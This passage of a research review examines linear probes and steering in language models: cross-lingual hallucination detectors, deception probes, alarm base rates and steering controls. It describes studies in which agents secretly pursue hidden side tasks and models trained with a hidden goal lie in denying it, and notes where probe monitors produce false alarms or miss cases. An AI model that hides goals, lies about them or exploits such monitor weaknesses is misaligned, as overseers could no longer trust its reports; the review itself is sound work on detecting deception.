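Rewriting the chat messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the standard probe was responding to the layout. The second probe, trained on both formats in both contexts, made far fewer mistakes.

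The second probe's success is weaker evidence that Llama represents being tested. Its conversational test prompts were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which Devbunova acknowledges are only an approximation, and another language model had rewritten the chat messages. The probe could have learned to recognise these sources, especially since its training and evaluation examples came from the same four sets.

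### Transfer to other languages and datasets

Testing a probe on data from another source makes such shortcuts less useful. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors of false answers in English or Arabic and tested them in both languages, using the same questions in each. The detectors used cosines and distances between activations at different layers, similar measures for attention, and token probabilities. The table shows the AUROC.

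| Model | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | English to English | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Silma | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Phi-4-mini's detector performed almost as well in the new language, while Silma's dropped to chance or slightly below. Aya's transferred well in only one direction. The test set had only 193 questions, so small differences mean little. Alansari and colleagues also rescaled the features separately for each language, using the whole test set, so using a detector this way would require a batch of examples in the new language.

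Transfer can also vary by task within one language. Rathmayr and colleagues applied their probes to a second English dataset without retraining. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, depending on the model that supplied the activations. The training data included summaries, so an unfamiliar task does not explain the drop.

### Probes for deception

Linear probes for deception did well in early tests. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained them to distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive arguments by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80 per cent for those above 7 billion, and over 90 per cent for versions trained to reason. They then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and looked for another, finding about 20 directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen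 14B. Deception may be spread over many directions, or the probes may have detected many incidental differences between the deceptive and non-deceptive arguments.

*Position* (2026) later tested published deception probes on honest texts that resembled deceptive ones, and the probes often flagged harmless sarcasm or recited falsehoods as deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when probes were matched to types of deception. The matches were chosen after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. The pair of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in probe performance.

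Training on more varied data seems to help probes generalise. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on several writing styles had mean AUROCs of 0.979 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.983 in Gemma 3 27B on styles absent from their training data. Some of the earlier failures may therefore come from narrow training sets rather than missing information in the activations.

Even with better data, it can be unclear which examples are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is most concerned with models that try to create false beliefs to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may just be responding to the name, and one told to act as a liar may be playing a part. Some prompts seem to change what a model treats as true, in which case its false statement is arguably honest.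 A probe with a high AUROC on any of these examples could still miss deliberate deception.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by looking for statements that a model takes to be false, whatever its intention. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts and tested them on AI agents, some of which had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. The score was the difference between the probe's outputs for the answers "Yes" and "No".

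On one set of agent tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agent's actions. The language models did not see the agent's system prompt or reasoning. Activations can carry information from the system prompt, which may have given the probe an advantage. But steps before the agent began the side task counted as negatives, so recognising the hidden instruction would not have been enough for a high score.

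The clearest evidence that the probe adds information beyond the text comes from two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, although training had given only one of them that goal. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell from the text which denial was a lie. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. A constant difference between the two models' activations could happen to produce this result, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also report AUROCs of up to 0.997 for telling a model's true hidden goal from other goals. Their strongest probes are small neural networks that combine several layers and tokens, so a single projection might not do as well.

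### Thresholds and base rates

The AUROC does not depend on how common the positives are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose one case in 1,000 is bad, and a threshold catches 95 per cent of bad cases with false alarms on 1 per cent of good ones. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are bad and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also goes off for 999 of the 99,900 good cases. Only 95 of 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are correct. In general, if π is the share of bad cases, h the share of them caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

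share of correct alarms = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

If one case in ten were bad, 91 per cent of alarms at the same threshold would be correct. A balanced test set can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be in practice. When bad cases are rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few bad cases. In the first example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would make about half the alarms correct.

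A high AUROC does not guarantee good performance at low false-alarm rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran records of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a linear probe for false statements to its activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive records when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent when it allowed 1 per cent. If the scores had followed normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with this AUROC would have caught about 71 per cent at the 1 per cent rate, so some neutral turns must have had unusually high scores.

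In the test with the two denials, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe detected 94 per cent of lies at a threshold set on other data, with a false-positive rate of 3 per cent. If one denial in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3 per cent of alarms would be correct, despite the AUROC of 0.995. The probe may be accurate enough to choose which transcripts to check by other means, but not to justify acting on an alarm alone.

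### Controls for an intervention

In Rathmayr and colleagues' experiment, the activations predicted the errors but cannot have caused them, because the activations came from a different model from the one that wrote the answers. Testing for a causal effect requires intervening on the model that produces the behaviour.

Adding any sufficiently long vector will change a model's output, so a steering experiment needs random vectors of the same length for comparison. In the study of distressed users described earlier, a random direction raised Qwen's refusals of harmless requests exactly as much as the refusal probe's direction did. One random direction is not enough, since it may happen to have an unusual effect. With 19 random directions, a tested direction that is no different from them has only a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect.

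Ablating a random direction of equal length is not a fair control for directional ablation, because it can remove a much smaller vector from the activation. If an activation has norm 100 and a cosine of 0.12 with the tested direction, ablating that direction removes a vector of length 12. In 4,096 dimensions, the activation's cosine with a random direction is typically about 0.016, so ablating the random direction removes a vector of length about 1.6. A better control subtracts a random vector of length 12.

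The size of the added vector, or dose, also needs a meaningful scale. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, computed directions in Llama-3.1-8B for deception, sycophancy and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. They scaled each direction so that a dose of 1 covers the gap between the average activations with and without the behaviour, and tested doses from −2 to 2. They steered at five consecutive layers, and because earlier additions remain in the stream, the total shift by the fifth can be well above one gap.

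Strong steering can produce the intended behaviour while damaging the text. When Bajwa and Poesio steered with a difference-in-means direction for sycophancy, a dose of 1 raised the judged sycophancy of replies to maths questions from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10. Coherence was 9.2 at a dose of 0.5, 4.2 at a dose of 1 and 1 at a dose of 2. The judge was a language model, and they did not compare its scores with human ratings. With only 24 replies per setting, it is hard to tell how much of the increase was sycophancy and how much was broken text that repeated the user's claim.

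Even if intervening on a direction has a clean effect and the text stays fluent, this does not show that the model normally uses that direction. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but has no effect on later layers. The second has a strong effect on later layers, but is 0 for both kinds of request. The direction (1, 1)/√2 separates the requests perfectly because of the first coordinate. Giving a harmless request the same projection as a harmful one moves its activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which changes the model's behaviour only because the second coordinate is no longer 0. The direction therefore passes the prediction and intervention tests through different coordinates.

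Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this illusion in 2023 and reported cases of it in trained language models. In 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that explanations most researchers find reasonable would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the reported cases were artefacts of how the interventions were set up. The example shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is. Researchers can test for it by splitting the direction into the part that varies across ordinary prompts and the part that does not, then intervening on each separately.

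### Whether the best detector is the best direction for steering

The same noise cancellation that makes a direction ideal for detecting a behaviour can make it worse for steering. Suppose a behaviour raises the first coordinate by 1, while unrelated variation shifts both coordinates by the same amount. Projecting onto (1, −1) perfectly separates examples with the behaviour from those without it, because the unrelated variation cancels. The difference in means, (1, 0), separates them less well. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second coordinate, which the behaviour leaves unchanged.

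Bajwa and Poesio compared difference-in-means directions with those of probes trained by logistic regression. They also varied how the probe combined tokens: using only the last one, averaging over all of them, or learning how much weight each should get. To measure steering, they had the model judge whether a transcript showed the behaviour and recorded the gap between the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". The effect is

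effect = (gap after steering − gap without the behaviour) / (gap with the behaviour − gap without it)

If the gap is −0.6 for honest transcripts, 0.2 for deceptive ones and −0.2 for honest ones after steering, then steering shifts the gap by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so the effect is 0.5. The table lists the best direction for each purpose on new kinds of data.

| Behaviour | Best for detection | AUROC | Detection layer | Best for steering | Steering layers |
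|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, averaged tokens | 0.722 | 12 | Difference in means | 11 to 15 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, averaged tokens | 0.774 | 20 | Difference in means | 6 to 10 |
| Sycophancy | Difference in means, last token | 0.879 | 19 | Logistic regression, learned weights | 6 to 10 |

The best detector and the best steering direction differed for all three behaviours, but the comparison for sycophancy is incomplete. The best sycophancy detector was a last-token direction, and Bajwa and Poesio never steered with those, so it might also have steered well. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their final words, which favours methods that can concentrate on those tokens. The mismatch for sycophancy may therefore reflect the dataset more than sycophancy itself. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layers using difference-in-means directions,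 which gave that method a slight advantage.

For deception and high stakes, the directions that are "best for steering" are mostly those that best change the model's verdict on a transcript. In new conversations, a dose of 2 along the difference-in-means direction for high stakes had an effect of 1.34 on that verdict, but raised the score for the model's own replies only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. No deception direction changed the score for replies by more than 1.4 points on new data. For sycophancy, the dose that raised the score for replies to 9.4 had the opposite effect on the verdict (−0.92).

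A direction that steers poorly can still be useful for detection, as *Position* notes, but poor steering weakens any claim that the direction is part of how the model produces the behaviour. Good steering results are weak evidence that a direction is useful for detection, and research on steering reliability found that they can also vary between prompts.

### What a claim about behaviour requires

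The evidence a report needs depends on what it claims about the measure.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The measure predicts the behaviour | AUROC on data from a new source, with the layer, token position and direction already fixed | A similar AUROC from length, topic or format alone |
| It adds to the model's output | A gain over a baseline with the full reply and token probabilities, on the same examples | No gain once the baseline is strong |
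| It can serve as an alarm | The share of bad cases caught, the false-alarm rate and the expected share of bad cases | More false alarms than anyone could check |
| Changing it changes the behaviour | Effects on complete replies at several doses, with matched random controls | The same effect from random directions, or an effect only in incoherent text |
| The model normally uses it | Changes in behaviour when the intervention is limited to variation found on ordinary prompts | An effect that comes only from a part that never varies on such prompts |

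Researchers can make any of these claims more credible by deciding in advance what counts as success. Li and colleagues fixed their analysis before examining the labels. Only Llama's original multiple-choice result passed their strict check that the gain from activations was reliably above 0.02. Rathmayr and colleagues decided to replace their probe design only if an alternative improved the AUROC on new data by more than 0.015. The best improvement was 0.010, so they kept the original design, but they reported that the alternative had scored slightly higher.
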